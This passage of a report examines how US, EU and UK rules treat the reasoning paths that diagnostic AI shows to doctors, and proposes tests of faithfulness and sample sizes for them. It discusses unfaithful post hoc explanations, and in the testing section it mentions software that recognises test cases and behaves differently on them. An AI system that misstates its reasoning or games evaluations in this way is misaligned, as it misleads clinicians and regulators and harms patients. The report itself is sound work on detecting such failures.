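But the guidance recommends no test of whether the displayed variables influenced the recommendation. It relies on plain-language descriptions and, in some cases, usability testing. Suppose a language model diagnoses a patient from a clinical note, then writes a path that names three findings and cites a guideline. The developer adds an accurate description of the model, its training data and its validation. This would appear to meet all the agency's recommendations, and a usability test could confirm that doctors understand the path. Only an intervention, such as editing the path and rerunning the case, would reveal that the path had no effect on the diagnosis.

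This approach has a reasonable defence. The criterion is meant to ensure that doctors rely on their own judgement, and even an unfaithful path can support this if they can confirm its findings and its rule. For such paths, medical validity and traceability may therefore serve the law's purpose as well as faithfulness would. The defence is weaker when doctors cannot confirm a finding.

The criterion also assumes that doctors who have time to review the basis will do so effectively. The agency considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and regards urgency as one of its causes. But the clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' first study faced no emergency, and they still agreed with about two thirds of the software's wrong diagnoses even when they were shown explanations.

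The exemption also gives developers a reason to make a path look reviewable, because they avoid the agency's review before sale if they can argue that their software meets all four criteria. The path that justified the exemption may therefore reach doctors without any regulator having examined it.

### Transparency principles and source attributes

The FDA has separate principles for software that is a device, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it published in 2024 with Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). They define transparency as giving the right people clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. Logic includes information about how the device reached a result. A post hoc path would not meet that definition if it misdescribed the computation. But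 the principles are voluntary, and "when available" allows a developer to provide no account of the logic.

The FDA may issue more guidance. In August, it requested comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper imposes no duties. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

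Another US office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's programmes for exchanging records. In January 2024, ONC published a rule revising its certification criteria for decision support (ONC, 2024). Since January 2025, the revised criteria have required certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 "source attributes" (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it.

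The 31 attributes describe the tool as a whole, and none requires an explanation of any individual prediction. A developer could therefore supply all of them truthfully for a system that generates its reasoning paths after making its predictions. The attributes would still help a hospital notice, for example, that all the training images came from one place.

Even this requirement is about to end. In October 2026, the office finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, which removes both the source attributes and a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the date most of the rule takes effect, so the old requirement still applies in early December. The original proposal would have eliminated 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes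 to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule eliminates 14 but still drops the source attributes.

Nonalgorithmic summarises the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened this information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the information had always been mainly for the hospital teams that buy the software and oversee its safety, rather than for clinicians at the bedside. That objection is persuasive for reasoning paths because, although a doctor can check a finding on a film, they cannot find out at the bedside how the developer validated the concept extractor.

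Under the two US changes of 2026, a text-based rule system that meets the four criteria gets no FDA review, and after 28 December its developer will no longer have to disclose the source attributes. A hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in the contract.

### The European Union's rules and their dates

The European Union has no equivalent of the US exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosing an individual patient is generally a device, whether it analyzes an X-ray or a clinical note. Developers must support performance claims with clinical evidence. Article 7 forbids them to mislead users by claiming that a device has properties it lacks. The article doesn't mention explanations, but it could plausibly cover a claim that a path shows how the software reached its diagnosis when the path was generated afterward.

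The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic software. The toy X-ray system would almost certainly qualify. It is less clear whether a purely rule-based system counts as AI under the Act. The recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people but include systems that infer from encoded knowledge, so a rule engine that infers diagnoses from a medical ontology would probably count.

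Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be complete and correct, and must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The article does not define a good explanation or require a test of faithfulness, but instructions that present a post hoc path as the software's reasoning would be incorrect. A developer could instead describe the path accurately, for example as "a comparison of the finished diagnosis with medical knowledge".

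Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. A reasoning path could contribute to this oversight by helping doctors recognise wrong diagnoses, even if the path were unfaithful. If doctors accepted the path without checking it, even a faithful one would contribute little. Article 14 is therefore closer to the fourth premise of the transparency argument, that readers can notice errors, than to the first.

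Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This wording implies faithfulness, because an explanation that cites a finding the system didn't use would be false. But the right covers only systems in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Ordinary diagnostic devices are high-risk under a different provision, so a patient whose X-ray the toy system misread would have no claim under Article 86.

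Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The starting date of Article 86 is harder to determine. Its part of the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the article has little practical effect until the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply.

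The requirements for medical devices could still change before 2028. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the European Commission can limit requirements where laws on medical devices and other products already contain similar ones.

The United Kingdom has its own device regulations but no general statute like the AI Act. The closest equivalent is a set of voluntary principles that the MHRA wrote with the FDA and Health Canada. MHRA and FDA officials are also discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

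| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Could a convincing post hoc path satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption, fourth criterion | In force | In practice yes, unless someone tests whether the path is the real basis |
| Principles of the US, Canadian and UK regulators | Voluntary | Not as an account of the logic, but a developer may omit the logic |
| US source attributes | In force until 28 December | The question doesn't arise, because they require no path |
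| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 7 | In force | Probably, if the developer doesn't present it as the software's reasoning |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Yes, if the instructions describe it correctly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | It could contribute, if it helps people oversee the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Does not cover most diagnostic devices | No, if it misstates the system's role |

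### Evidence a reviewer could request

None of these texts lists the tests that would show whether a reasoning path is what its developer claims. The next table therefore combines methods from the research literature rather than summarizing existing law. A reviewer could be a regulator, an independent laboratory or a hospital's purchasing committee. "Model access" means the ability to change something inside the software and rerun it. "New data" means new expert labels, test cases or answers from clinicians.

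| Developer's claim | Test | Failing result | Model access | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ontology helps to produce the diagnosis | Disable it, or alter a rule, and rerun the same patients | No diagnosis changes | Yes | No |
| The screen shows the rules that ran | Compare the path with the program's log, or recompute the result | The path contains a step that did not run, or omits one that did | Yes | No |
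| Each finding means what its name says | Compare findings with expert labels at several hospitals, by patient subgroup and by combination of findings | Accuracy drops at a new hospital, in a subgroup, or when a finding occurs alone | No | Yes |
| Doctors can correct the findings | Replace wrong findings with expert labels in all patients, including those with a correct diagnosis | Corrections spoil as many diagnoses as they repair | Yes | Yes |
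| Nothing bypasses the findings | Keep one patient's findings and substitute another patient's image or note | The diagnosis changes | Yes | No |
| The answer comes from the knowledge graph | Replace a fact, or remove a necessary link | The answer stays the same while the path still cites the graph | Yes | Yes |
| Others can reproduce the path later | Rerun stored cases with the recorded versions of the model, rules and ontology | A version is missing, or the result differs without explanation | Yes | No |
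| The path helps doctors notice errors | Show clinicians right and wrong outputs, with and without the path | They reject no more wrong diagnoses with the path, or reject more right ones | No | Yes |

A developer only needs to pass the tests that match its claims. Almughamisi and colleagues' first chest X-ray system would fail the first test because its ontology works on predictions that are already final. A hospital could still use the classifier if it was accurate enough, but the developer could not describe the rules as reasons for the diagnosis.

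A reviewer could settle the first two claims about the original toy system, and rule out a bypass, by reading the program. Most of the remaining work concerns the network. The version with a second score computed from the pixels would fail the bypass test.

A text-based rule system needs different test cases. The labelled notes should include a relative's findings, findings the doctor has excluded and tests nobody performed, because a program can easily attach a false statement to a patient in these cases. If a language model writes the final explanation, as in Fan and colleagues' system, the reviewer should compare that explanation with Prolog's record of the rules.

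### How many cases the tests need

Small samples can make a weak system look acceptable. Suppose a reviewer wants to know how accurately a network detects effusions in patients with a normal heart. In a random sample of 200 films, perhaps 15%, or 30 films, show an effusion and a normal heart. If the network gets 27 of them right, its measured accuracy is 90%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 385 such films. Searching the archive for them is less work than collecting the same number through random sampling, which would take about 2,600 films.

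The bypass test is easier to run on many cases because it needs no expert labels. If a reviewer substitutes a random patient's film in 300 cases and no diagnosis changes, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, because with no changes in n independent cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. The reviewer should include borderline cases, since a small hidden contribution from the film may change a diagnosis only when the findings leave it uncertain.

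Reader studies need many wrong diagnoses. To detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong diagnoses that doctors reject, a study needs roughly 95 readings of wrong diagnoses with the path and 95 without it, and more if the same doctors read many cases. If the software is wrong 15% of the time, each condition would need over 600 readings in total. Researchers can include extra wrong diagnoses to save time, but doctors who expect many errors may check more carefully than they would at work. The study should also include correct diagnoses with wrong paths, to test whether doctors read the path or only judge the diagnosis.

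### Who can run the tests, and when

Six of the eight tests require model access, which hospitals rarely have. But a hospital can make the test results a condition of purchase and choose the test cases itself. The developer should not see these cases in advance, because it could program the software to recognise them and respond differently. Nonalgorithmic similarly recommends contracts that require the developer to supply the source attributes, and to supply them again at every model update.

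Updates to the ontology need the same attention as updates to the network. A new release can move a concept within the hierarchy or retire it, and a changed rule can alter diagnoses without any retraining. The path should therefore record the name of each source and the version of each component. The FDA gives a guideline's date or version as an example of how to identify a source. After each release, the developer could rerun a set of stored cases, for example 1,000. If six diagnoses changed, a clinician would need to review only those six to decide whether the new rule was better.

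Once the software is in use, records of human review provide further evidence. In a Medicare pilot, for example, AI helped decide in advance whether to pay for treatment. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and review by clinicians raised the figure to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of 38 percentage points). A hospital could keep similar records of which findings and diagnoses its doctors override. These records would miss errors that doctors accept, so the hospital would also have to review a random sample of the diagnoses on which doctor and software agreed.
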